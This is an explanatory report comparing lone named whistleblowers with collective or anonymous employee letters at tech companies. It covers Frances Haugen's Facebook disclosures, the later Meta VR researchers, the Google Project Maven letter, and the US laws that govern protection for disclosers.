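# Lone Named Whistleblowers and Collective or Anonymous Employee Letters in Tech

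## The forms of insider disclosure and how they are compared

Insider disclosure happens when current or former employees take information or a warning about their employer to people who might act on it: a regulator, a legislature, a journalist, the public, or sometimes the company's own leaders. It has happened often at technology companies since 2018, when several thousand Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, disclosed a large set of internal documents under her own name. In 2024 thirteen current and former employees of the AI developers OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. In July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the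 US government for tools to slow AI down if needed (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

The press tends to call all of these people whistleblowers, but each US agency defines the word to suit its own work, according to *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The study itself mostly uses "disclosers" instead. Someone who signs a petition about company policy may be reporting nothing that any agency would recognise as wrongdoing, so it is more useful to describe what people did than to call them all whistleblowers.

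### Three separate choices

An insider who decides to speak out chooses whether to act alone or with others, whether to give a name, and whether to provide documents. These choices are separate, but the famous cases make them look like one. Haugen acted alone, gave her name and provided documents, so people come to assume that other lone insiders do the same, and that a letter is a general complaint from a large group.

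In practice the choices combine freely. The Panama Papers source was one unnamed person with a huge number of records from an offshore law firm. *Pacing the Frontier* had more than a thousand signers and made a policy request without internal records to support it. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 wrote to the company's oversight bodies under their own names. Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account of events in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

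Insiders can differ in their use of documents even within one case. In 2007 two Boeing auditors, Matthew Neumann and Nicholas Tides, were in touch with a Seattle reporter about the company's checks on its financial computer systems. Neumann described pressure to return good audit results, but he knew of no specific examples when the reporter asked about auditors being told to change their findings. Tides forwarded work emails and internal documents. Boeing fired both men, and their lawsuit led to one of the clearest American rulings on insiders who go to the press.

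Many signatures show that a view is common among staff, but they are weaker evidence that the view is correct. Giving a name lets outsiders check that the speaker held the job and could have seen the events. It also exposes the speaker to punishment by the employer. Documents let readers test a claim without trusting the person who made it, but disclosing them raises issues of confidentiality and trade secret law much more directly than stating an opinion does.

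### Degrees of anonymity

"Anonymous" covers several different situations. In the mildest, colleagues know the whistleblower's name but the public does not. The National Communication Association's *Whistleblowing, anonymity, and the Norwegian National Lottery* describes a whistleblower who stayed unnamed to the public for 29 months although 17 other people knew who it was.

More often the insider confides in one lawyer, journalist or organiser. This arrangement is usually called confidentiality. Transparency International's *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?* defines it as the person reporting giving their name on condition that nobody reveals it without their consent. Reporters at the *New York Times* kept secret the identity of Thomas Tamm, a US Justice Department lawyer. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, lets a lawyer submit a tip for a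 client who stays anonymous. Organisers of collective letters have adopted the same arrangement. They count anonymous signers without naming them, and for some 2026 letters they checked that these signers worked where they said they did.

Another form of disclosure comes from a person whom nobody can identify, such as the Panama Papers source, who hid their own identity. The Scottish whistleblowing ombudsman (INWO), in *Anonymity and unnamed concerns*, uses "anonymous" only for this situation and "unnamed" when anyone knows the person's identity. Berendt and Schiffner (2022), in *Whistleblower protection in the digital age*, argue that computer science can now provide truly anonymous communication for the first time.

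Anonymity can be lost. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Only four of the 30 had sought anonymity. All four had it for a time, but two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were later identified. As Beri and Baker acknowledge, the figure of four is probably low because cases are more likely to become famous, and so to be listed, when the whistleblower is publicly known. Boeing found its two auditors by monitoring their work computers and email. The content of a disclosure can also identify its source, and the risk grows with detail. For example, leaking a memo that only six people received narrows the suspects to those six.

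Staying anonymous also largely rules out legal action over retaliation. An employee who sues over a dismissal usually has to show that the employer knew or suspected who had spoken. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 federal laws, does not accept anonymous complaints because its investigators must examine what the employer did to a particular person.

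Being named can protect a whistleblower as well as endanger them. Beri and Baker point out that an employer may hesitate to punish someone the public is watching. The Society of Professional Journalists' *The Whistleblower Project* also says that public disclosure offers more protection and is more effective, but warns that it "guarantees" ruined professional relationships.

### Four effects, and what would count as evidence

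Legal exposure is the risk that an insider will lose a job, face a lawsuit or prosecution, or forfeit pay or equity for speaking. The best evidence of it comes from termination letters, court filings and contract clauses. Boeing's letters to the two auditors explicitly cited their contact with the media, which is some of the clearest evidence of this kind. Outcomes measure the risk imperfectly, because an insider who suffered no retaliation may have had no legal protection, only an employer that chose not to act. Beri and Baker found retaliation in 57–67% of their 30 cases (the range reflects gaps in the record), but they sampled well-known disclosures that had succeeded, so the figure cannot be used to estimate an ordinary employee's risk of retaliation.

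Credibility is the degree to which an audience believes the insider. The cleanest test would be to show people the same report with and without a name. Outside the laboratory, credibility can be judged by the responses of those who stand to lose something by being wrong, such as a regulator who opens an investigation or a company that concedes the facts. Press attention is weaker evidence, since a striking number of signatures will attract journalists whether or not they believe the complaint. *The Motivations of Anonymous Whistle-Blowers*, a study of 8,500 US federal employees, starts from the assumption that anonymous whistleblowers give up credibility in exchange for protection from reprisal. Experiments would be needed to measure that loss and to test whether more signatories or supporting documents can make up for it.

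Specificity is the extent to which a statement names events, dates, products, people or records that others can check, so it can be judged from the text itself. The Seattle newspaper's report that Boeing had failed internal and external audits for three years gives readers something to look up, while "The company puts speed before safety" does not. A specific claim can be wrong, but others can then show that it is. Vagueness has more than one cause. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* faulted the 2024 letter for thin detail but allowed that the signers' contracts might be the reason.

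Company response means what the employer does about the substance of the complaint, such as dropping a contract, rewriting a policy, opening a reporting channel, or carrying on as before. The dismissal of the person who complained belongs under legal exposure, to avoid counting it twice. Dated decisions are good evidence of a response, unlike expressions of respect for open debate. It is hard to show that a protest caused a change, because companies seldom say that a letter changed their minds, and protests usually coincide with bad press, worried customers and other possible causes. A change within days of a protest suggests that the protest caused it but does not prove it.

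### What American law protects

Most of the companies in question are American, and the default rule in American employment law, employment at will, is unusual. Under it, a worker without a written contract can generally lose their job for "good cause, bad cause, or no cause at all", in the words of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The rule holds in every state but Montana, according to *Filling in the Gap* (Ali, 2026). An employee who criticises the company is therefore unprotected unless an exception applies.

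Some exceptions to at-will employment come from statutes, such as the bans on dismissal for race or sex, and others come from judges. In a 1959 California case, a court sided with a man whom the Teamsters union had fired for refusing to lie to the state legislature, ruling that such a dismissal violated public policy. Courts have since read that exception narrowly. Ali describes a West Virginia cable technician who told his managers that co-workers were sabotaging communication lines to earn overtime. He lost his case even though the sabotage was a crime under state law and someone had allegedly died because the lines were down. The court read the criminal statute as protecting only property.

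Contracts further restrict what employees can say. A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to reveal the employer's non-public information. A non-disparagement agreement goes further and forbids criticism, even if it is based on public facts. Judges sometimes refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but few employees want to test this in court, and legal advice is expensive. Most of the specialists GAO interviewed said that broad or unclear agreements discourage reporting, and can do so even when no court would uphold them.

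Disclosed documents may also contain trade secrets. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research group LawAI, defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because it is secret and that the company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Employees who wrongfully disclose one risk a lawsuit and even criminal charges. Since 2016, federal law has granted immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover giving the same file to a newspaper.

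In ordinary speech, retaliation is any punishment for speaking up, such as dismissal, demotion or harassment. The law is much narrower and forbids only punishment for a protected disclosure, meaning a report that a statute or court shields because of its content, its recipient or both. The employee must also connect the punishment to the report. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objections to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She denies discriminating, and outsiders have little means of telling who is right.

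An insider's legal protection depends on what they report and to whom, and hardly at all on whether the warning is important. Ali illustrates the first condition with the case of Catherine Coward, a psychiatric nurse in Georgia whose hospital fired her after she told her supervisor that severe understaffing had made a patient's suicide attempt possible. Her claim under the state's whistleblower law failed because understaffing broke no Georgia law. LawAI gives the hypothetical case of an AI tester who finds that a model, with a little manipulation, gives extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon, and whose company releases the model anyway. California's general whistleblower statute would not cover the tester's report to the government unless the company had broken a law or regulation. The state has since passed a narrower statute for AI staff, SB 53, which covers certain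 catastrophic risks.

The Boeing case was decided on the second condition. The auditors relied on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law against corporate fraud that protects employees of publicly traded companies. In *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company*, Silverman (2011), writing for a federal appeals court, held that the provision they invoked covers reports to three kinds of recipient: federal regulators and law enforcement, Congress, and supervisors or others in the company with authority to investigate. Silverman wrote, "Leaks to the media are not protected." The judges did not have to decide whether the auditors were right about the audits. Silverman contrasted the statute with the one for federal government employees, which protects "any disclosure" of listed kinds of wrongdoing or danger and which courts have applied to conversations with reporters.

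A few states also protect reports of dangers that break no law. Sayidali and colleagues name only New York, but Ali adds Maine and, for workplace dangers, Colorado, and LawAI adds Illinois. New York's statute still requires the employee to report to a supervisor or a public body. Some states require employees to report inside the company first and others require them to report to the government first, so an employee can lose protection by reporting in the wrong order. Congress has been considering an AI Whistleblower Protection Act that would cover serious dangers as well as crimes. In its *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI insiders, asks legislators to add to the bill protection for public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

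An accurate warning about a lawful but dangerous product, given to a newspaper, may thus have no whistleblower statute behind it. Speaking as a group can change the position somewhat, because US labour law separately shields some joint action by employees over their working conditions. Sorted by the three choices, the main cases look like this, with the Panama Papers source added for contrast:

| Case | People | Names shown | Documents carried |
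|---|---|---|---|
| Google letter against Project Maven, 2018 | Several thousand | Within Google | No |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook, 2021 | One | Yes | Yes |
| Right-to-warn letter, 2024 | 13 | Some | No |
| AI staff letters, 2026 | Hundreds; 1,134 on *Pacing the Frontier* | Some | No |
| Dismissed OpenAI safety researchers, 2026 | Three | Yes | No, their own account |
| Panama Papers source | One | No | Yes |

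## Frances Haugen's Facebook documents and later Meta disclosures

Frances Haugen is the best-known named insider in the technology industry. For almost three weeks in September 2021, newspaper readers saw Facebook's internal research but knew nothing about the person who had copied it, until she identified herself on television on 3 October. This delay makes it fairly easy to separate the effects of the documents from the effects of her being named.

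### From unnamed source to named insider

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 and worked on its civic integrity team, which dealt with elections and misinformation. She left in May 2021 with copies of a large body of internal research, much of it posted where ordinary employees could read it. Axios' *Facebook whistleblower's moment* (2021) puts the quantity at thousands of pages, while CBS News puts it at tens of thousands of documents. Axios reports that she downloaded the material, but Cadwalladr (2026), in *‘We have a $1tn company acting desperate’*, describes her photographing the records one by one and giving them to Jeff Horwitz, a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*. Photographing a screen is slow, but it leaves no record of a download. Haugen told Cadwalladr that she got probably half or more of the material out in a couple of weeks, and that she and Horwitz had to work out together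 how the pieces connected.

A mutual colleague also sent her to lawyers at Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit that represents insiders. Its founder, John Tye, had himself been a whistleblower at the US State Department. Tye told Julia Angwin, a journalist at The Markup, that he and Haugen first spoke for about 20 minutes over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. His first advice was to file disclosures with the SEC, and Haugen hesitated.

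Haugen's lawyers filed at least eight complaints, identifying her only as "our anonymous client". They accused Facebook of misleading investors for years through its securities filings, testimony to Congress, and statements online and to the press. Sherry (2021), in *Facebook whistleblower asserts company concealed the extent of harm it causes*, notes that outsiders rarely see such complaints because the process is usually anonymous and confidential. These became public only because the CBS programme *60 Minutes* obtained them and published some.

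The *Journal* began its series, the Facebook Files, on 13 September. Its articles covered subjects including Instagram's effect on teenagers, a programme that exempted celebrities from the usual rules, and drug cartels' use of the platform. Consequences followed quickly, while the source was still anonymous. On 27 September Facebook paused Instagram Kids, a planned version of the app for children under 13. Two days later it gave Congress two complete research decks and published them, as its head of research announced in Raychoudhury (2021), *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*. On 30 September senators questioned Antigone Davis, the company's head of safety. During those weeks outsiders could not assess the source's character or job title, but few needed to, because Facebook disputed the interpretation of the documents and not their authenticity.

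Haugen gave her name on *60 Minutes*, in a CBS News broadcast titled *Whistleblower* that presented this as her chance to explain why she had acted. Axios thought her complaints were "largely familiar" by then, but judged that they gained specificity and depth because she was a former member of the integrity team who still said she loved the company. Giving her name let people judge how she knew things that were not on the slides, such as how the company made decisions and why staff had given up on fixing certain problems, though it did not make the slides themselves easier to check.

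When Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October, senators could question her in public, which they could hardly have done with an unnamed source. She explained how Facebook's ranking system rewards posts that provoke reactions, and she proposed changes to the law. Several times she told senators that she had not worked on the subject they were asking about. Later that month a group of news organisations published more stories based on redacted copies of the documents that her lawyers had supplied to Congress.

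### The slide on teenage girls

The most quoted document was a slide from a 2019 research deck on what Facebook's researchers called hard life moments, such as loneliness or worries about body image. The slide's title, which DesignTAXI reproduces, was "But, we make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." A March 2020 presentation, which the *Journal* also quoted, put the share at 32%.

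That number comes from a much smaller group than the title suggests. The researchers surveyed Instagram users in six countries, assigning each person at random to one of six questions and then, by a partly random process, to one additional set of questions on a particular problem. Users who said they had experienced a problem then said whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or made no difference. Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* reports, in notes the company added before release, that fewer than 150 teenage girls across all six countries answered the questions about body image. Even with a properly random sample of 150, sampling error means that a reported one in three could reflect a true figure anywhere from about 26% to 41%.

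Facebook's main objection was that the one in three were girls who already said they had body image issues, so the slide did not show that Instagram harmed a third of all teenage girls. About two thirds of the girls with such issues reported no change or an improvement. In its notes on the decks, the company also pointed out that the survey covered only Instagram users, so it offered no comparison with teenagers who did not use the app, and that every result rested on participants' own perceptions. Engadget's *Facebook publishes slides on how Instagram affects teen mental health* reported that Facebook repeated on several slides, including one titled "One in five teens say that Instagram makes them feel worse about themselves", that the research could not support causal claims. Raychoudhury also said that internal slides deliberately highlight the worst results because the researchers want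 colleagues to fix them.

The objection about the denominator is right, and repeating "one in three teen girls" without the qualification overstates the finding. But Facebook's own researchers, not the newspaper, wrote the title.

The survey's weakness also matters less for the accusation Haugen's lawyers actually made, that executives told the public something different from what they had read. The *Journal* article, included in a hearing record (U.S. House of Representatives, 2021), presented the slides alongside two public statements from the same year. In March 2021, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told Congress that using social apps to connect with other people can have mental health benefits. In May, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters that research he had seen suggested the effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". If Mosseri had better research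 in mind, his statement may have been fair. If he had only surveys like this one, they were too weak to show whether the effect was small or large.

Outsiders could argue at this level of detail because they had the slide. If Haugen had only told a reporter that Facebook knew Instagram was bad for girls, Facebook could have denied it, and nobody would have learned about the survey's routing or the 150 answers.

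### What the law protected

Haugen had left Facebook before the articles appeared, so the company could no longer fire her, but it could have sued her for breaking her confidentiality agreement or for taking trade secrets. Whether she had a defence depended on what she reported and to whom.

No federal whistleblower statute protects a person simply for reporting that an app makes some teenagers feel worse about their bodies, but misleading investors falls within the SEC's remit. According to BusinessWorld's *Whistleblower says Facebook put profit before reining in hate speech*, Tye said the complaints relied on Facebook being publicly traded. His approach turned warnings about harm to users, which have little legal protection on their own, into protected reports of possible securities fraud. Each complaint therefore had to pair an internal finding with a public statement that the finding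 contradicted.

According to JD Supra, two statutes protect people who report securities violations. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the Boeing auditors relied on, covers employees who reasonably believe that their company has committed certain kinds of fraud or broken an SEC rule. Employees who face retaliation must first complain to the Department of Labor, normally within 180 days, and can win back their jobs and lost pay.

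The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is more generous because it lets the employee go straight to a federal court, allows several years to do so and doubles the back pay. It also created the SEC's award programme, which pays a whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money collected when a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million. For these purposes, the act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives the SEC information about a violation of the securities laws.

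The Supreme Court applied that definition in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* in 2018. Paul Somers was a vice president at Digital Realty, a California data-centre company. He reported suspected securities violations to senior management but not to the SEC, and the company fired him. A federal appeals court ruled in his favour in 2017, reasoning that "whistleblower" could have two meanings, according to Goodwin's *U.S. Supreme Court Restricts Reach of Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018). On this reading, an employee had to inform the SEC to collect an award but not to be protected from retaliation. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected it. Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court, 9-0, Denies Bid to Expand Whistleblower Protections* (2018) reported that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg conceded that the plain text "undoubtedly shields fewer individuals from retaliation than the alternative",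 but held that it was clear.

An employee who complains only inside the company can still use Sarbanes-Oxley, as Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Limits Whistleblower Protections Under Dodd-Frank* notes, but has no claim under Dodd-Frank. Someone who has also reported to the SEC gains Dodd-Frank protection for the internal complaint as well. The standard advice to worried employees after *Digital Realty* was therefore to file with the SEC early, before any dismissal, even though many companies would rather hear about the problem first. Tye gave Haugen the same advice. Filing through a lawyer also let her qualify as a whistleblower under Dodd-Frank without being named, although anyone who wants an award has to identify themselves to the SEC before it pays.

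These statutes deal mainly with retaliation at work. Whistleblowers can also be sued over the documents, and section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code protects them in part. It grants immunity under federal and state trade secret law for confidential reports to officials and lawyers and for disclosures in court documents filed under seal. An employee who sues over retaliation may also share the secret with a lawyer and use it in the case if any filing containing it is sealed. Employers must mention the immunity in contracts that govern confidential information. An employer that leaves it out cannot recover extra damages or legal fees if it later sues that employee over trade secrets.

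The immunity covers only trade secret claims, however, so a company can still sue for breach of contract. It does not excuse breaking into files the employee had no right to open. Reporting to an official also does not settle how much an employee may take. Mary Cafasso copied tens of thousands of pages, an amount comparable to Haugen's, from a subsidiary of the defence contractor General Dynamics while preparing a fraud claim. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California upheld a ruling against her. The judges left open whether public policy can ever excuse such copying, but they found hers far too indiscriminate to qualify.

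Giving the records to Horwitz was the riskiest thing she did. None of these three laws covers disclosure to the press, and reporting to the SEC first does not protect a whistleblower who then gives the same records to a reporter.

| Who receives the records | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank | Trade-secret immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Yes | Yes | Yes, if in confidence |
| Congress | Yes | Only if the person has also reported to the SEC | Probably, if in confidence |
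| Supervisor | Yes | Only if the person has also reported to the SEC | Not covered |
| Newspaper | No | No | No |

Facebook did not sue Haugen. A lawsuit would have looked like punishment for speaking to Congress, and it would have invited arguments in court about documents the company wanted people to forget. Because not suing was the company's choice, the next insider to give files to a newspaper could not count on the same treatment.

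### How Facebook responded

Facebook first replied in general terms. Lena Pietsch, a spokeswoman, said it was "just not true" that the company encouraged bad content and did nothing, and Nick Clegg, a vice president, called it "ludicrous" to blame social media for the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

Facebook's statement after the Senate hearing focused on Haugen herself. It described her as a former product manager who had worked there for less than two years, had no direct reports and had never attended a decision meeting with top executives. It added that she had testified more than six times that she did not work on the subject in question. These points, even if true, did not change what the slides showed, but they did bear on the parts of her testimony that relied on her own judgement, above all her claim that executives knowingly put profit before safety. A junior employee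 can copy a document that shows what researchers found, but may not know why executives ignored it. Facebook could make this argument only after Haugen had been identified.

Zuckerberg answered in a note to employees, which he also published. He called it "deeply illogical" to claim that Facebook pushes angry content for profit, since advertisers do not want their ads next to it. He asked why a company that wanted to ignore research would pay for so much of it, and complained that critics had used the research to construct a false narrative. He also warned that attacking companies for studying their own effects would discourage them from doing such research.

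Facebook's clearest concession was pausing Instagram Kids. The pause came 13 days after the *Journal*'s article on teenagers, so it is reasonable to think the documents played a large part, but more than 40 state attorneys general had also asked Facebook in May to drop the project. Mosseri said when he announced the pause that he still believed in building the app, so Facebook had postponed the product without accepting the criticism.

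The company responded by restricting internal research. Jason Sattizahn, a researcher who worked there from 2018 to 2024, told the Senate that managers locked down internal groups after Haugen's disclosure and instructed researchers to write reports in ways that limited the company's risk (Sattizahn, 2025, *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*). He later wrote that, with rare exceptions, lawyers reviewed every report he published after 2021 and edited the results (Sattizahn, 2025, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*). Sattizahn is a critic of the company, which denies that lawyers edit results. However, senators have cited internal records that give his account some support. The records describe a "Social Issues Protocol" that requires extra review of research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying.

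If Sattizahn is right, Haugen's success made it harder for others to repeat what she did. Her strongest evidence was candid research that many employees could open, and afterwards the company had less research of that kind and gave fewer employees access to it. In early 2025 Andrew Bosworth, the company's chief technology officer, told staff that people think a leak will put pressure on the company to change things, but "the opposite is more likely".

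### What became of the complaints

Haugen's lawyers filed two more SEC complaints in February 2022, this time about the company's claims to be fighting misinformation (Popovich, 2022, *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Files More Complaints with SEC*). The SEC has announced no enforcement action on any of the complaints. It often does not comment on closed investigations, so its silence does not show whether its staff thought the legal theory was wrong, too hard to prove or not worth pursuing.

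The documents had more effect elsewhere. Meta (2026), Facebook's name since October 2021, says in a quarterly report that government investigations over a former employee's allegations and release of documents began in September 2021. Shareholders began suing in late October 2021 on much the same theory as the SEC complaints. In September 2024 a judge dismissed some of their claims but let those about content enforcement and user well-being go forward, without deciding whether they were true. In March 2026 Meta was still asking the court to dismiss the latest version of the suit.

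Whistleblower Aid had also shared some of the records with the attorneys general of several states, including California, Vermont and Tennessee. That disclosure got far less attention than the SEC filings but may have mattered more. A large group of states later sued Meta over features they said were designed to keep young people hooked. The case reached trial in federal court in August 2026, and another named insider, the former Facebook engineer Arturo Béjar, was a leading witness, according to Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). On 26 August Meta settled with US attorneys general over its child safety features. Haugen called the settlement a great jumping-off point for regulation, Hughes (2026) reported for the legal news service MLex. A few days later, Hughes credited the insiders who had taken documents, along with other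 former employees, in the comment *Former Meta employees who shared documents crucial to US AGs' cases* (2026).

In October 2026 Cadwalladr wrote that nobody in Silicon Valley had faced any accountability in the five years since Haugen spoke. That seems too strong given the settlement, though the wait was long and no executive has lost a job over the findings. Haugen's records were only one source among several by the time the states went to trial, since other insiders had come forward and a state that sues can obtain internal documents through the court.

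### Six researchers and virtual reality

Six researchers, two of them current employees and four former ones, made the next large document disclosure at Meta. They sent it to Congress on 14 May 2025, and it concerned child safety, mainly on Meta's virtual reality (VR) headsets. Whistleblower Aid represented them too. Its press release, *Multiple Company Whistleblowers Expose Meta for Repeatedly Covering Up Dangers to Kids* (2025), says they also filed with the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The *Washington Post* published the story on 8 September, and two of the six, Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified by name the next day. Savage had led research on young people's safety in VR. The other four remained unnamed.

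Each of the six whistleblowers made a separate sworn declaration under a code name such as Alpha, Beta, Charlie or Delta, so this was neither a lone disclosure nor a typical collective letter. Together they supplied thousands of pages of records. Their lawyers knew who they were, and readers could trace a claim to a specific declaration and then to a numbered exhibit.

They accused Meta of suppressing evidence of harm so that it could deny knowing about it. Sattizahn testified that researchers in Germany heard that children using the headsets had received demands for sex acts and nude photographs, and that Meta told him to erase the evidence. According to the press release, a teenager had told researchers that strangers regularly made sexual advances to a sibling under ten. Another allegation concerned Project Salsa, an internal effort to lower the minimum age for the headsets from 13 to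 10. When one researcher felt uneasy about instructions to avoid evidence of harm to children, a manager told the researcher to "swallow that ick". In *Statement of Cayce Savage*, Savage (2025) told the senators that Meta was not interested in listening to its users or putting their safety first.

Sattizahn also reported that in one of his studies, 44% of VR users said they had experienced some harm in the previous three weeks, from rudeness (39%) to physical sexual advances (14%). Among women, 23% reported verbal sexual advances, compared with 9% of men. His statement gives no sample size for the study, so the figures are open to the same questions as the Instagram slide. Rudeness accounts for much of the 44%, but the more serious categories are alarming on their own.

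The four unnamed researchers do not seem to have lost credibility with their main audience. A week after the hearing, ten senators from both parties wrote to Zuckerberg, and their letter (U.S. Senate, 2025) cites Charlie and Delta in its footnotes in the same way as Alpha and Beta, who had testified. It cites one exhibit for the finding that 57.5% of real teenagers on the headsets lie about their age, and another, from Charlie, for the claim that Instagram automatically closed user reports, including reports of child exploitation, if nobody had acted on them within two days. The missing names made little difference because the senators had sworn statements, company records and lawyers who could vouch for the witnesses. It also helped that Alpha and Beta were willing to testify on camera.

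Meta responded much as it had to Haugen. Dani Lever, a spokeswoman, said the researchers had stitched examples together "to fit a predetermined and false narrative". MyJoyOnline reported that Meta called the documents "selectively leaked" and said it had approved nearly 180 studies at Reality Labs, its VR division, on issues including youth safety and well-being. Lever said of the erased material that privacy rules require companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's verifiable consent.

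Sattizahn replied to each point in his written answers to the Senate. He wrote that the researchers had never claimed Meta banned all safety research, and that they had carried out many of the 180 studies themselves. Their complaint was that lawyers altered or removed the results, which the number of approved studies does not address. On deletion, he said that the team had not interviewed the younger child or recorded identifying details, and that the mother had consented. The dispute over deletion depends on what the recordings contained, and if Meta erased them, as he says it did, the best evidence is gone.

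### The unnamed researchers lose their jobs

Two of the four unnamed researchers, Charlie and Delta, were still working at Meta when they made their disclosure. In July 2026 they identified themselves publicly as Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge in a complaint that Senator Charles Grassley (2026) forwarded to Meta with a request for answers. Meta had told DeFriez in January 2026 that it was dismissing him, and it dismissed Sevedge in May. The company attributed DeFriez's dismissal to a reorganisation, and the men's lawyers expect it to defend both dismissals that way. They say that both men had excellent reviews and that each was the only person on his team to lose his job.

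Their letter describes several ways in which Meta could have identified them. The committee had published the declarations, which described the men's roles and the concerns they had raised at work. The *Post* quoted word for word from a message that a Meta lawyer had sent to DeFriez personally in 2023, and its reporters had shown Meta the original when they asked for comment. Meta also records which employees open which files, and it marks some documents with a code unique to each reader. At least one of the documents sent to the committee carried such a code. The exact quotations and original files that made the disclosure convincing could also have helped Meta identify the people who supplied them.

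Meta's lawyers also sought the names in court. In November 2025 they asked Sattizahn about the men's identities, and a judge upheld his refusal to answer. In February 2026 they asked him to confirm the names during cross-examination in New Mexico's consumer protection case against the company. The jury in that case found that Meta made false or misleading statements and took unfair advantage of children's inexperience, according to an Associated Press report carried by DRG News (2026), and it awarded the state $375 million.

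This evidence does not prove that Meta dismissed the men because of their disclosure. The lawyers' letter gives one side's account, and one detail in it complicates their case. It says that after the *Post* story appeared, DeFriez shared it on an internal forum and human resources deleted his post. His manager then told him that human resources had been watching him for seven months because of his complaints about internal censorship. That monitoring would have begun around February 2025, about three months before the disclosure to Congress. Meta may therefore have seen him as a nuisance before it had any reason to suspect that he was Charlie. Punishing him for his internal complaints might also be unlawful, but that would be a different claim requiring different evidence.

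The men's earlier anonymity also makes their case harder, because they have to show that Meta knew who they were. Meta is already using lack of knowledge as a defence against another insider, a former head of security at its messaging service WhatsApp. It has asked a judge to dismiss his retaliation suit, arguing that he has not shown that the managers responsible knew about his reports, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*. This defence is probably why the letter about DeFriez and Sevedge goes into so much detail about access logs and watermarks.

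Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published a memoir, *Careless People*, under her own name in 2025. Meta argued successfully that the book broke a non-disparagement agreement. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* that the resulting order barred Wynn-Williams from promoting the book but left her publisher free to do so. She sued Meta in June 2026, alleging among other things that the company sent someone to watch her at a literary festival in Wales, where she says she did not speak in public.

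## The 2018 Google letter against Project Maven

In 2018, several thousand Google employees tried to stop the company's military contract for Project Maven by signing a letter. The letter contained no internal documents, unlike Haugen's disclosure of Facebook's research three years later. Google let the contract lapse, and journalists still treat the case as the model of a successful staff protest. But over the same months, Google also faced pressure from reporters publishing leaked details of the contract and from some employees resigning over it.

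### A contract that most staff had not heard of

The Department of Defense founded Project Maven on 26 April 2017 with the memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and Maven's first task was to provide software that would find objects in the footage. The department began with 38 classes of object, chosen mainly for the war against Islamic State.

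Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 on an 18-month contract, as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia company. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had used this arrangement to conceal its role. According to The New Republic's *Big Tech's Unholy Alliance With the Pentagon*, more than ten employees began working on a surveillance system resembling Google Earth that the military could use to pick out vehicles and people in real time.

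Some of the staff who knew about the work objected from the start. One of the campaign's organisers, using the pseudonym Kim, told the writer and tech worker Ben Tarnoff that at least a dozen teams had heard of Maven by January 2018, and that a group of objectors took their concerns to Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, and to the company's human resources and ethics compliance staff. When this had no effect, they described the project in a post on Google's internal social network. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019) reports that most employees first heard of Maven through an unsanctioned post of this kind. An article excerpted by the AI Now Institute credits the engineer Liz Fong-Jones with spreading the alarm in a blog post. The public found out on 6 March, when Conger and Cameron reported the contract in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* for the technology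 site Gizmodo, relying on unnamed sources.

### The letter and its signatures

The objectors then wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Their letter begins "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war" and ends by demanding that Google cancel Project Maven immediately and adopt, publish and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* includes the full letter.

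Much of the signers' argument concerned Google's own interests. They predicted lasting damage to its brand and its ability to hire, at a time when it was already struggling to keep the public's trust. They also argued that Google could not pass moral responsibility for its technology to third parties. Greene had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons, but the signers replied that once the military had it, it could easily be used for those purposes. They also rejected the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were taking part too.

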